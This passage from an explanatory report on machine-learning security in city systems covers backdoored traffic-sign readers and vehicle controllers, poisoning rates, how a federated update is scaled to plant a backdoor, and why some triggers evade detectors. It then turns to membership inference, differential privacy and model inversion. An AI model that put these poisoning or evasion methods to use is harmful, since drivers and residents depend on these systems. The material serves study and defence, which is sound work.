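| Congestion | 3.99 m/s | 3.64 m/s | 13.45 m | Speeds up at 0.18 m/s² | Brakes at 2.1 m/s² |
| Crash | 3.99 m/s | 2.23 m/s | 2.17 m | Brakes at 2.98 m/s² | Speeds up at 0.78 m/s² |

In the congestion attack, a related trigger made the car accelerate again five seconds after it braked. The disturbance spread to the drivers behind, and some cars came to a complete stop. In the crash attack, the self-driving car hit the car ahead within a second in all 20 simulated runs. The researchers suggest that the motive is an insurance claim by the accomplice, because in many countries the driver behind is always at fault. The collision speed works out at only about 9 km/h, which fits that motive.

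Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for one without a backdoor. Checks for false sensor data would not catch the attack, because the sensors report the accomplice's real speed and position. Screening the training data for odd values would not help much either, because Wang and colleagues chose triggers closer to the average of the genuine data than the cutoff that includes 99% of genuine samples. The drawback of such triggers for the attacker is that an innocent driver might set off the backdoor by chance and reveal that something is wrong.

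### Ways in, and how many altered examples they need

An attacker who only supplies data has less control than a dishonest trainer, but may need very little control. In *FRBAT*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor in traffic-sign models without knowing the network's design or training method. Their trigger is a patch of transparent ink that glows green under an ultraviolet lamp. For the training data, they pasted faint green four-sided shapes onto photographs and changed the photographs' labels. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label in digital tests on one type of network.

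| Share of training pictures altered | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.1% | 8.8% | 72.8% |
| 2% | 92.7% | 19.2% | 92.5% |
| 5% | 94.5% | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 97.2% | 98.5% | 99.6% |

The German collection is much larger than the Belgian one, so altering 1% of it changes many more pictures. This suggests that the number of altered pictures matters as well as their share. The paper reports identical results for altering 2% of the Belgian pictures and for using a trigger that covers 2% of each picture, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

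Outdoors, the ink worked best in the dark. By day, the pattern was not clearly visible at three metres or more. At night, the attack's success rate at four metres ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on the angle. Someone therefore has to stand near the sign with a 120-watt lamp as the target vehicle arrives, which makes the attack easier to notice, even though the ink itself is invisible.

An attacker who doesn't know the network's design also risks failure. On German signs, an older method called FTrojan succeeded every time against one network and 0.3% of the time against another. Some attacks leave every label correct, so checking the labels by hand won't catch them. COMBAT, a 2024 method of this kind, succeeded in 90% to 95% of cases on average across the three collections.

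The routes compare as follows.

| Way in | What the attacker controls | Altered examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced training | The data, the training settings and the finished parameters | 10% was enough for the digits of Gu and colleagues, and 1% for the vehicle controller of Wang and colleagues |
| Training data from a third party | Some pictures and their labels | 1% to 5% for Wu and colleagues, depending on the collection |
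| Downloaded model | The model before the customer retrains it | None among the customer's own pictures |
| Edited weights | The model file | None for the edit itself |
| Federated updates | One or more of the devices that take part | No fixed share, because the attacker can enlarge an update |
| Crowdsourced readings | The attacker's own phones or sensors | Depends on how many honest devices cover the same place |

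In federated learning, the server never receives the altered examples. In the simplest version, it averages the devices' updates, u₁ to uₙ, and adds the result to the parameters:

new θ = θ + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

If 100 devices take part and the attacker wants to add a change b that contains a backdoor, the attacker's device can send 100 × b. Averaging then divides this by 100, which leaves b. The number of altered pictures on the device hardly matters, provided there are enough to compute b.

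Crowdsourced traffic data has a different weakness, because nobody labels it by hand. A forecasting model learns to predict each reading from the one before it, so an attacker whose phones report an unusual pattern and then a jam supplies both the trigger and the false label. One road produces about 105,000 five-minute readings a year. If 1% were enough, as it was for the vehicle controller, the attacker would need about 88 hours of false readings. On a busy road, other drivers' phones would outnumber the attacker's and dilute each false reading, so a quiet street is an easier target.

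Poisoning without a trigger is easier to notice. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment on collaborative training in which altering 10% of the data made a model misclassify one target class 99% of the time. They note that a normal accuracy test would probably catch this. Such poisoning is more dangerous where a model retrains automatically on incoming data and nobody repeats the test.

### Reconstructing the trigger

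Someone who has the model can search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, takes each possible label z in turn and looks for a pattern p that

makes the average of L(θ, x with p pasted in, z) over clean photographs + λ × (area of p) as small as possible

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. Turning every sign into a speed limit normally takes a large patch. If a backdoor leads to that label, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough. The program therefore compares the areas and looks for a label whose patch is unusually small:

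anomaly index = (distance of the area from the median area) ÷ (1.48 × median of all such distances)

Suppose the patches for five labels cover 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median size is 100 pixels, and the patches differ from it by 80, 10, 0, 5 and 10 pixels, so the median difference is 10. The 20-pixel patch has an index of 80 ÷ 14.8, or 5.4. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

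The ink trigger stayed below 2 on all three sign collections. Wu and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that they varied its shape and used a faint colour, so the model didn't depend on one small, distinct pattern. A backdoor that turns each digit into the next one is also hard to find this way, because no single label stands out. The tester would have to check every pair of labels, which means 1,560 searches for 40 kinds of sign. The method also can't easily be applied to the vehicle controller, which outputs an acceleration, so there are no labels to compare.

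### Testing mixed inputs

A method called STRIP checks each incoming picture for a trigger by overlaying it with several others and running the model on every mixture. The model's answers for an ordinary stop sign vary with the picture mixed in, but if the sign carries a strong trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's label.

Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the answers are, puts a number on this. If pᵢ is the share of mixtures that receive label i, then

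entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Ten mixtures that all produce "speed limit" have an entropy of 0. If the answers split four, three, two and one among four labels, the entropy is about 1.85. The software raises an alarm when the entropy is too low.

An attacker can plan for this mixing test by training the trigger to work only on stop signs. Mixing in other pictures may then switch the backdoor off, so the model's answers vary as they would for a clean picture. A faint trigger may also disappear in the mixture. Mixing is doubtful for traffic controllers because, as Wang and colleagues note, averaging two plausible sets of vehicle positions and speeds may give a set that could not occur. The method also requires many runs of the model for each picture, which is a burden for a roadside camera.

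### Pruning and retraining

Gu's group found neurons in the US sign model that responded only to the trigger. To prune such neurons, the tester runs clean photographs through the network, notes which neurons stay almost inactive, and removes them in the hope of removing the backdoor too. If the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary sign reading, removing it also makes the model worse at reading signs.

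Removing more than 100 neurons sharply reduced the ink-trigger attack's success on Belgian and Chinese signs, but pruning did not remove the backdoor from the German model. Retraining all three models on a small set of clean pictures did not stop the attack, which still worked more than 85% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also tried four newer repair methods. MCR blends the parameters of different versions of the model, and NAD retrains the original model using a cleaned copy as a guide. I-BAU searches for patterns that cause errors and trains the model to ignore them. FT-SAM retrains the model towards parameters that can be changed slightly with little effect. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after each repair.

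| Repair | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| MCR | 94.4% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| NAD | 89.4% | 91.2% | 98.6% |
| I-BAU | 12.1% | 82.0% | 85.7% |
| FT-SAM | 0.5% | 93.9% | 76.7% |

FT-SAM almost eliminated the backdoor in the German model but barely weakened the one in the Belgian model. I-BAU cut accuracy on clean Chinese signs from 65.8% to 43.7%. A city that applied either method would not know which outcome it got, because measuring the attack's success rate requires the trigger.

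A supplier that still has the training data can also check it with spectral signatures or activation clustering, two methods that Wang's group describes. Both compare the network's internal values for all the training pictures with the same label. Pictures of real speed limit signs and relabelled stop signs may form separate groups, and someone can then inspect the smaller one. This is a good reason to keep the training data, although a city that buys only the finished model can't run the check itself.

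### Robust aggregation of updates

A federated learning server can limit the size of each update, or take the median of the updates instead of the average. Suppose four honest devices send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to one parameter, and an attacker sends 50. The average is 10.84, but the median is 1.1, so the attacker's enlarged update has almost no effect if the server uses the median.

A patient attacker can propose values within the normal range. Proposing 1.2 instead of 50 still moves the median from 1.05 to 1.1, and the attacker can repeat this every round. Honest devices tend to correct errors on ordinary pictures, but they have few or no pictures of the trigger, so their updates do little to counter the backdoor.

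The median also fails if the attacker controls more than half of the devices, and it can exclude honest devices with unusual data. For example, cameras in a city's only snowy district might send updates that look as odd as an attacker's. Some systems also protect residents' privacy by encrypting updates so that the server can read only their total, but this prevents the server from comparing one device with another.

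### What an audit found in Slovak speed cameras

A backdoor in ordinary software is easier to look for than one in a model, because an engineer can read the code and inspect the hardware. In August 2026, Slovakia's National Security Authority examined a borrowed NERO R-ONE speed camera at the interior ministry's request. The warning it then issued, *Varovanie* (Národný bezpečnostný úrad, 2026), lists remote-access functions that the user could not fully configure, communication settings that differed from the documentation, and weak software security. It also raises doubts about where the hardware and software came from.

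According to Politis' *Russian Technology Linked to ‘Cypriot’ Traffic Cameras in Slovakia* (2026), the television channel Markíza, which said it had obtained the full analysis, reported that the camera had an undocumented mobile-network module, stored 12 Russian phone numbers and could receive commands by text message. Anyone on the camera's network could also watch its pictures without a password.

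Only two of the Slovak traffic cameras were on trial, and 279 was the size of the ministry's whole programme, according to Politis. Tom's Hardware's *Slovakia discovers Russian backdoors in 279 new traffic cameras* overstated this by describing nearly 300 newly installed cameras. *Do kamier sa dalo nabúrať na diaľku* (Nemec, 2026) reports that the ministry has since removed the two cameras. *Slovakia Warns of Cyber Risks in Road Speed Cameras* (Paganini, 2026) notes that the authority did not say the equipment contained a proven backdoor. The supplier denies that remote control was possible, according to Rádio RSI English's *Soitron Rejects Claims of Remote Control and Security Risks* (2026), and the authorities have announced no evidence that the cameras sent data to Russia.

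None of these findings concerns a trained model, but the cameras' certification shows a problem that also applies to models. The cameras had passed an official test, but the certifying body said it had checked only how accurately they measured speed, not where they came from, according to Rádio RSI English's *Dispute Over Russian Components in Slovak Road Cameras* (2026). An accuracy test can miss a backdoor in a model in the same way, and opening up the device would not reveal it. The auditors could find an extra modem or a list of phone numbers in the cameras, but in a poisoned sign reader they would find the expected file of millions of numbers, with nothing to mark the few that respond to a yellow square.

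## Can a model reveal whose data it was trained on?

A model's parameters can carry traces of individual training records even if nobody has tampered with them. In membership inference, an attacker uses these traces to find out whether a record they already have, such as a list of someone's journeys, was in the training data. Attackers can also try to find out whether a record was included in published statistics, such as hourly passenger counts, which involve no model.

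### Why a model responds differently to records it has seen

Training lowers a model's loss more on the training records than on new ones. Suppose a plate reader gives the right character a score of 0.99 on a training photograph and 0.80 on a new one. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that score, so the losses are 0.01 and 0.22. In the simplest attack, the attacker sets a threshold between them, perhaps 0.1, and treats every record with a lower loss as a member of the training set.

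The difference is usually largest when a model overfits, meaning it does much better on its training data than on new data. Large networks trained on few records are prone to this. But overfitting is only part of the explanation. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) found that some image models were 100 times as vulnerable as others with the same gap between training and test accuracy.

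### Learning from shadow models

An attacker who sees only a model's scores doesn't know which scores are typical of members. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this with shadow models, which are stand-ins whose training data the attacker knows. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker collects or invents records similar to the target's training data.
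2. They train several shadow models, each on a random part of these records, preferably with the same method or cloud service that produced the target.
3. They query each shadow model with records it trained on and records it did not, and label the answers "in" or "out".
4. They train an attack model to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
5. They send the person's record to the target and pass its answer to the attack model.

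A shadow model only has to resemble the target in how each responds to its own training records. Unlike a surrogate, it doesn't have to give the same answers as the target.

One of the tests used check-ins from Bangkok on the social network Foursquare. Each profile recorded which of 318 map squares and 128 kinds of venue a person had visited, and a model built with Google's prediction service sorted people into 30 types. The model correctly classified everyone in its training data but only 67% of other people. With 60 shadow models, the attack flagged 98% of the people in the training data, and 67.8% of the people it flagged were in that data.

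Half the people in the test were members, and a flag would be less reliable where members are rarer. The figures imply that the attack also flagged about 47% of non-members. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates were members, it would flag 98 of them and about 4,600 non-members, so only about 2% of the people flagged would be members.

Shadow models also added little accuracy for the computation they require. According to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), a simple threshold came close to the accuracy of Shokri's attack. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) mostly used such a threshold to study leakage from adversarially trained models.

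### The likelihood-ratio attack and the cost of false alarms

A single threshold for every record ignores the fact that some records are easier than others. A sharp photograph of a clean plate has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The likelihood-ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues therefore works out what to expect for each record separately. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without, and converts each model's confidence p in the right answer to ln( p ÷ (1 − p) ). These values roughly follow a bell curve in each half, and the attacker computes

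ratio = (likelihood of the target's value among models trained with the record) ÷ (likelihood among models trained without it)

Suppose the values for a blurred plate average 6 with the record and 3 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target gives 5.5, the ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. For a sharp plate, the averages might be 6 and 5.5. The same 5.5 gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is weak evidence against membership.

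The table compares three attacks on the same two image classifiers. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that an attack wrongly flags.

| Attack | Average accuracy, 10 classes | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, 10 classes | Average accuracy, 100 classes | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
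| Shadow models, Shokri's method | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Most of the difference does not show up in average accuracy. The threshold attack beats chance only because it identifies non-members well, since their losses are sometimes very high. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where its predictions of membership should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

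Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show why average accuracy can mislead. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. They therefore recommend measuring how many people in the training data an attack identifies when it wrongly flags almost no one else.

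The likelihood-ratio attack requires training many models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for these results, at about six minutes each, or just over a day on one machine. Attacking a traffic model that takes a week to train would require far more computing time. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) proposes a test that needs less computation, but *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes the likelihood-ratio attack as the state of the art when enough shadow models are available. The need for many models also limits the evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that measuring success at low false-positive rates often requires too many trained models to be practical, and most of the studies of city data below report only averages.

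### Finding one passenger in London's counts

In *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017) attacked published counts of people at each place in each hour. The publisher trains no model, so the attacker has none to query and does not rely on overfitting. Every visit adds one to a count, so each person's journeys directly affect the published data. The attacker does train a model, but only to analyse the counts.

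An extra passenger is hard to notice in one hour but easier to notice over many. Suppose two people in a group of 100 normally use a small station in a given hour each morning, and the target uses it in that hour on 20 mornings in a row. The target adds 20 trips to an expected total of 40. If the other passengers come and go independently, that total typically varies by about 6, so the extra 20 stands out. In a group of 1,000, the expected total is 400 and typically varies by 20, so the target is much harder to detect.

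The London data came from Oyster cards, the city's prepaid travel cards, in March 2010. Pyrgelis and colleagues used the 10,000 busiest of about 4 million cards and counted them at 582 stations. The San Francisco data covered 534 taxis over three weeks in 2008, with downtown divided into 100 squares. For each of 150 targets per city, the researchers added up the movements of a group that either included the target or replaced the target with someone else, and the attacker had to work out whether the target was in the group.

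The attack was tested with three kinds of prior knowledge. In the first, the attacker knows where 1,100 of the cards were during the same week, including the target's, as a phone company might. The attacker forms groups from these cards, half with the target and half without, and trains a classifier on 400 sets of counts. The classifier uses seven summary figures per station, such as the mean, maximum and variance. In the other two, the attacker has earlier counts for groups and knows which included the target. These groups are the same as those in the new release in one case and different in the other.

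The table gives the results for London as AUC, the probability that an attack gives a higher score to a case that includes the target than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The results are for an attacker who chooses the best of four classifiers for each target. Where necessary, they are converted from the study's privacy-loss figures.

| What the attacker knows | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 | Groups of 9,500 |
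|---|---|---|---|
| Where 1,100 cards were in the same week | 0.84 | 0.63 | not tested |
| Earlier counts for the same groups | above 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Earlier counts for different groups | about 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Taxis were harder to find because their routes depend on their passengers. With known locations, the AUC for groups of 100 taxis was 0.72. Commuters' routines made them easier targets, particularly on working days. In groups of 1,000 that the attacker had seen before, the AUC was 0.97 using one Monday's counts and 0.80 using one Saturday's.

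The attack in the middle row is nearly perfect but also the least realistic. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) argues that the attacker would need hundreds of past counts labelled with the target's membership, which nobody has a reason to publish. The attack in the first row is more plausible, but the attacker already knows where the target went and learns only that the target was in the group. The busiest 10,000 cards are also unusually easy to find, and counts covering all 4 million would hide each passenger much better.

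### Totals from smart meters

A utility that publishes the total consumption of a street faces a similar problem. *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023) describes an attack by Rottondi and colleagues on totals with added noise, in which the attacker uses the correlation between a household's successive readings to infer whether the total includes a particular record. In a second attack, by Jia and colleagues, the attacker infers a resident's meter readings from that person's presence or absence.

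The number of homes in an electricity total matters most for hiding one household's use. If ten homes normally use 5 kilowatt-hours in an hour and the total falls to 4.4 whenever one family is away, a neighbour who knows the family's holiday dates can estimate its usual consumption. In a total for 1,000 homes, the same drop of 0.6 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. *Two Is Not Enough*, a 2017 study by Buescher and colleagues, examines how many homes a total must cover.

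These attacks concern totals, whereas an attacker targeting a trained demand-forecasting model would look for unusually small errors on a household's past readings. *A new membership inference attack that spots memorization* (2025) proposes an attack of this kind for predictive and generative models. The method compares the target model's loss with that of a reference model.

### Models that predict or generate journeys

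A mobility model uses a person's past locations to predict where they will go next. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) measured how strongly such models memorise training journeys. For each three-day journey in the training data, they collected at least 100 similar journeys by other people, none of which the model had trained on. They then had the model score all the journeys for likelihood and checked where the training journey ranked. Without memorisation, about 10% of training journeys should rank in the top tenth. For one standard network, the share in the top tenth was 21.8% on data from Shanghai, 67% on data from Shenzhen and 88.9% on data from a Japanese city.

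Kouam and colleagues did not run a membership attack, so these figures are not attack success rates, but they argue that the same difference in likelihood would help such an attack. Each model trained on only 2,000 journeys, and a city's model with far more data might memorise less about each person.

In the Shenzhen data, the model memorised people with regular movements most strongly. This seems to contradict Carlini and colleagues, who found that unusual images were the easiest to detect. A likely explanation is that a commuter repeats the same trip many times, so the training data contains many copies of it, while each image appears only once in a collection. People with regular movements and people with unusual ones may both be at risk, so a city can't protect people just by removing the most unusual records.

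Some researchers propose publishing artificial journeys instead of real ones. Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, attacked four journey generators with full access to their parameters. The AUC was 0.70 for MoveSim and between 0.49 and 0.51 for the other three. These three low scores are weak evidence of safety because the attack used one scoring rule for all journeys, without adjusting for how easy each one is to model. The same weakness made the simple threshold fail on images.

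One of those three, LSTM-TrajGAN, did much worse in a different test. It alters real journeys rather than generating them from scratch, so people whose journeys were altered for the release can be at risk even if the model never trained on them. In *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from a person's real journey to the nearest released one and guessed "member" if it was short. On check-ins from New York, this was right 98.5% of the time, and 81.8% when the attacker knew only a quarter of the person's visits. An attacker who set the distance threshold using only the released journeys did just as well. Cherigui and colleagues report only accuracy, so the share of people an attacker could expose with few false alarms is unknown.

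### When does membership matter?

Membership is sensitive when everyone in the data shares something private. Pyrgelis and colleagues give the example of movement data from Alzheimer's patients, where finding a person in the counts reveals the diagnosis. A city might hold similar data on passengers of a hospital shuttle, users of disabled travel passes or households that receive help with energy bills. Membership can also be sensitive when the data covers a short period or a small area, for example if a phone company publishes counts for the streets around a protest.

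Knowing that a person's record was in the training data reveals little when the data cover almost everyone. An attacker who finds that a London commuter's card was among 4 million in data from March 2010 learns only that the person used public transport. Similarly, a plate reader's training set might contain photographs of every car that passed a busy junction, and the attacker must already have such a photograph to check whether it was included.

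Even then, membership can be a first step towards other attacks. Attacks that locate a person from aggregate counts assume that the counts include that person, and some attacks that reconstruct records test each candidate for membership. A regulator could also use membership tests to check whether a company had trained on data it had promised to delete, although a false-positive rate of 47% would make the results poor evidence.

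### Differential privacy and the limit it sets

Some defences have almost no drawbacks. Shokri and colleagues' attack on a model of shopping habits was 92% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 66% when the model returned only a label without scores. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters during training, cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy from 66% to 72%. But these tests used an older attack and measured average accuracy. Neither defence helps with published counts, which involve no scores or training.

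Differential privacy gives a guarantee against every attack, including future ones. The publisher or developer adds random noise, so that the result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. More exactly, a method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × (probability that M(D′) is in S) + δ

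The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D include the target and D′ leave the target out, and let S be all the results that would make the attacker answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, the share of members the attacker finds. The one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of the training set's members. Without differential privacy, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% in one case and 27.6% in another. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the formula's limit exceeds 100% and doesn't constrain the attacker. A large δ also weakens the guarantee. At ε = 1, raising δ to 0.1 raises the limit to over 10%.

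The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Bouras and colleagues distinguish between protecting all of a user's journeys, one journey, several points within a journey, and a single location. If ε = 1 covers only one journey, someone with 40 journeys in the data may have a total ε of up to 40. They add that some journey generators have faulty proofs and so don't give the promised protection.

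### Noisy training and repeated releases

To train a model with differential privacy, the developer changes each training step. The program computes a separate gradient for every record, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed length C, adds them up and then adds random noise:

new θ = θ − η × (sum of the shortened gradients + noise) ÷ number of records

The cap stops an unusual record from changing the parameters much, and the noise hides its remaining influence. A larger cap, C, preserves more information but requires more noise. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, the total ε the developer will allow, and the program tracks how much has been used. Standard training of this kind protects each training record separately, so a developer who wants to protect a whole person must first combine or limit that person's records.

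Publishing statistics repeatedly also uses up the privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up. A transport agency that publishes weekly counts at ε = 1 reaches ε = 52 after a year. To keep the yearly total at 1, it would have to add 52 times as much noise each week. More careful accounting can reduce the total, but an agency that publishes indefinitely will eventually exhaust any fixed budget.

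### How much usefulness the noise costs

The basic method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, with a typical size of

(largest amount that one person can add to the counts) ÷ ε

The most active London card appeared at stations 207 times in the test week. At ε = 1, each hourly count therefore needs noise of about 207. That would change a count of 5,000 by only 4%, but most counts in the study were far smaller. For groups of 9,500 cards, the table shows the average error as a multiple of the true count, with an adjustment for very small counts.

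| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise that protects the whole week | 813 | 82 | 8.2 |
| Noise on 25 wave patterns that summarise the series | 6.1 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Improved wave method, with δ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Laplace noise that protects only one visit | 3.7 | 0.3 | 0.002 |

An error of 0.4 means that a true count of 50 typically appears as 30 or 70, which is too inaccurate for planning train services. At ε = 10, the wave methods are accurate to about 3%, but the formal guarantee is nearly meaningless. They also offered little practical protection at that level when Pyrgelis and colleagues gave their attacker perfect knowledge of the groups and trained the classifier on counts with the same kind of noise. The first wave method removed only 20% of the attacker's advantage over guessing, and the improved one removed almost none. At ε = 1, both still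 protected people well.

Energy totals involve the same trade-off. Suppose 500 homes use 125 kilowatt-hours in half an hour, and the utility caps each home's reading at 5 kilowatt-hours. Laplace noise at ε = 1 then changes a single total by about 5 kilowatt-hours, or 4%. To protect a whole day of 48 readings at the same ε, the noise must be 48 times as large, about 240 kilowatt-hours, which is nearly twice the total. Across 50,000 homes with the same average use, the same noise is an error of only 2%. A utility can therefore publish a private daily curve for a whole city much more easily than one for a few streets.

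Weak noise may still be worth adding to a trained model. Carlini and colleagues report preliminary evidence that it can stop their attack at low false-positive rates, even when ε is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. But the London results are a reason for caution, because the protection at ε = 10 shrank once the attacker trained on noisy data.

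## Can faces, journeys or household habits be reconstructed from a model?

Model inversion reveals information the attacker doesn't already have, unlike membership inference, which works only on a record they hold. Researchers use the term "model inversion" for four attacks that differ in what the attacker starts with and what they obtain.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker gets |
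|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | A model, and most of one person's details | The missing detail |
| Class inversion | A model that recognises named people, and a name | A picture that the model labels with that name |
| Feature inversion | The numbers a network computed from one picture | An approximation of that picture |
| Gradient inversion | A device's update in federated learning | An approximation of the data on the device |

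### Working out a missing detail

Suppose an energy company's model predicts a home's daily use as 4 kilowatt-hours, plus 2 for each resident, plus 7 if there is an electric car. A neighbour knows that three people live next door and has seen a bill showing average use of 16.8 kilowatt-hours a day. The model predicts 17 with a car and 10 without, so the household almost certainly has one.

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, introduced this kind of attack with a medical model. It predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin from age, height, other medicines and two genes. The attacker knows the patient's dose and some background, and tries every possible version of a gene. Each version gets a weight:

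weight = how common these values are × how likely the gap between predicted and actual dose would be

The attacker picks the version with the largest weight. For one gene, this guess was correct up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing without the model.

Most of that success comes from general correlations rather than from the target's own record in the training data. The neighbour's sum relies on a general link between cars and electricity use, so it works equally well for a home the company never had data on. Fredrikson and colleagues found that their attack was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, by Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, reports a later attack, based on confidence scores, that clearly outperforms its predecessors. But *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compared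 it and others with imputation, an ordinary statistical guess from correlations. Three attacks did worse than imputation and a fourth did about as well.

Some decision trees have a clearer leak. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack on trees trained on lifestyle surveys, where the published model showed how many respondents had reached each branch. The attack used those counts to infer answers to intimate questions, with no false positives among people in the training data. It was much less precise for everyone else. A city that publishes a decision tree can avoid this leak by removing the counts.

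### Searching for a face from a name

The same 2015 study reconstructed faces. The attacker has a model that labels photographs with names, knows one of the names, and starts from a blank picture. Each step changes the pixels to raise the model's confidence in that name:

new x = x − λ × gradient of (1 − confidence in the name) with respect to x

where λ is the step size. This is the same search as in impersonation, but without an attack budget.

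The models were trained to recognise 40 people from seven photographs each. To judge the results, the researchers showed crowd workers a reconstruction next to five photographs and asked them to pick the person or say that none matched. For the simplest model, workers answered correctly 75% of the time, and they identified the person up to 87% of the time when that person's photograph was among the five. Random guessing would score under 20%. Reconstruction took 1.4 seconds on the simplest model and 11 to 21 minutes on two more complex networks, where the reconstructed faces were fainter or blurrier.

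The researchers also used the method to sharpen blurred faces, which matters to cities that blur passers-by before publishing street footage. The sharpening can work only if the blurred person was in the model's training data.

Class inversion is a threat only when a class represents a single person. A plate reader's classes are characters, so inverting one would produce, for example, a typical 8, and inverting a pedestrian detector would produce something like a generic pedestrian. Many face recognition systems also have no class for each person, because they compare stored lists of numbers that represent faces.

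### Realistic faces and misleading scores

On deep networks, a search over raw pixels tends to produce patterns that no one would recognise. In 2020, Zhang, Jia and colleagues, in *The Secret Revealer*, first trained an image generator on public photographs of other people. The generator G turns a short list of numbers w into a face, and the attacker searches for the w that

makes −ln( confidence in the name, given the picture G(w) ) + λ × (penalty for an unnatural face) as small as possible

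Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. Every candidate now looks roughly like a face, so the search only has to find the right one. Zhang and colleagues report that this method improved identification accuracy by about 75% over earlier work. They also argue that accurate models are more exposed, because the attack exploits the same link between features and names that makes them accurate.

Studies of later attacks reported success rates above 90%. Almost all of them counted a reconstruction as correct if a second model, trained on the same private photographs, identified it as the right person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) rechecked 27 set-ups, using Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, to judge whether the reconstruction and four real photographs showed the same person. The table gives some of the results.

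| Attack | Private photographs | Public photographs behind the generator | Success by the usual measure | Success when Gemini compared the faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ, portraits from the web | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces, faces in works of art | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLGMI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
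| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA | 90.1% | 79.9% |

Many of the reconstructions counted as successes were adversarial examples, pictures that a model labels with the right name although they don't resemble the person. They transferred to the second model because it was trained for the same task on the same data. In one test, the second model accepted 89% of the reconstructions that looked like someone else, but under 1% of unrelated photographs labelled with the same names.

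Gemini correctly matched 94% of pairs of photographs of the same person and wrongly matched 4% of pairs of different people, so it may have missed a few good reconstructions. That error is far too small to explain a fall from 91% to 28%.

The corrected figures still show a leak. The highest came from attackers who used public photographs from the same collection as the private ones. An outsider attacking a city's system would be unlikely to have such photographs. When attackers used ordinary web portraits instead, the corrected rates in the main comparison ranged from 27% to 55%.

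### Rebuilding a face from a stored template

Researchers call the list of numbers that a face recognition system stores for each person a template. Operators store templates partly because they look meaningless. However, Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, turned leaked templates back into realistic portraits. Their attack works as follows:

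1. The attacker takes a public image generator that draws a person from a template, though only from templates made by its own recogniser.
2. They run a public collection of photographs through both that recogniser and the target system's, which gives two templates for each face.
3. They train a small network of three layers to convert the target's kind of template into the generator's kind.
4. They convert the stolen template and let the generator draw the face.

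The attacker must be able to send pictures to the target's recogniser but doesn't need to know its parameters. Han and colleagues tested 1,000 photographs of people who weren't in their training data, and counted how often four other recognisers accepted the reconstructed face as the person in the photograph. They set each recogniser to accept 1% of strangers.

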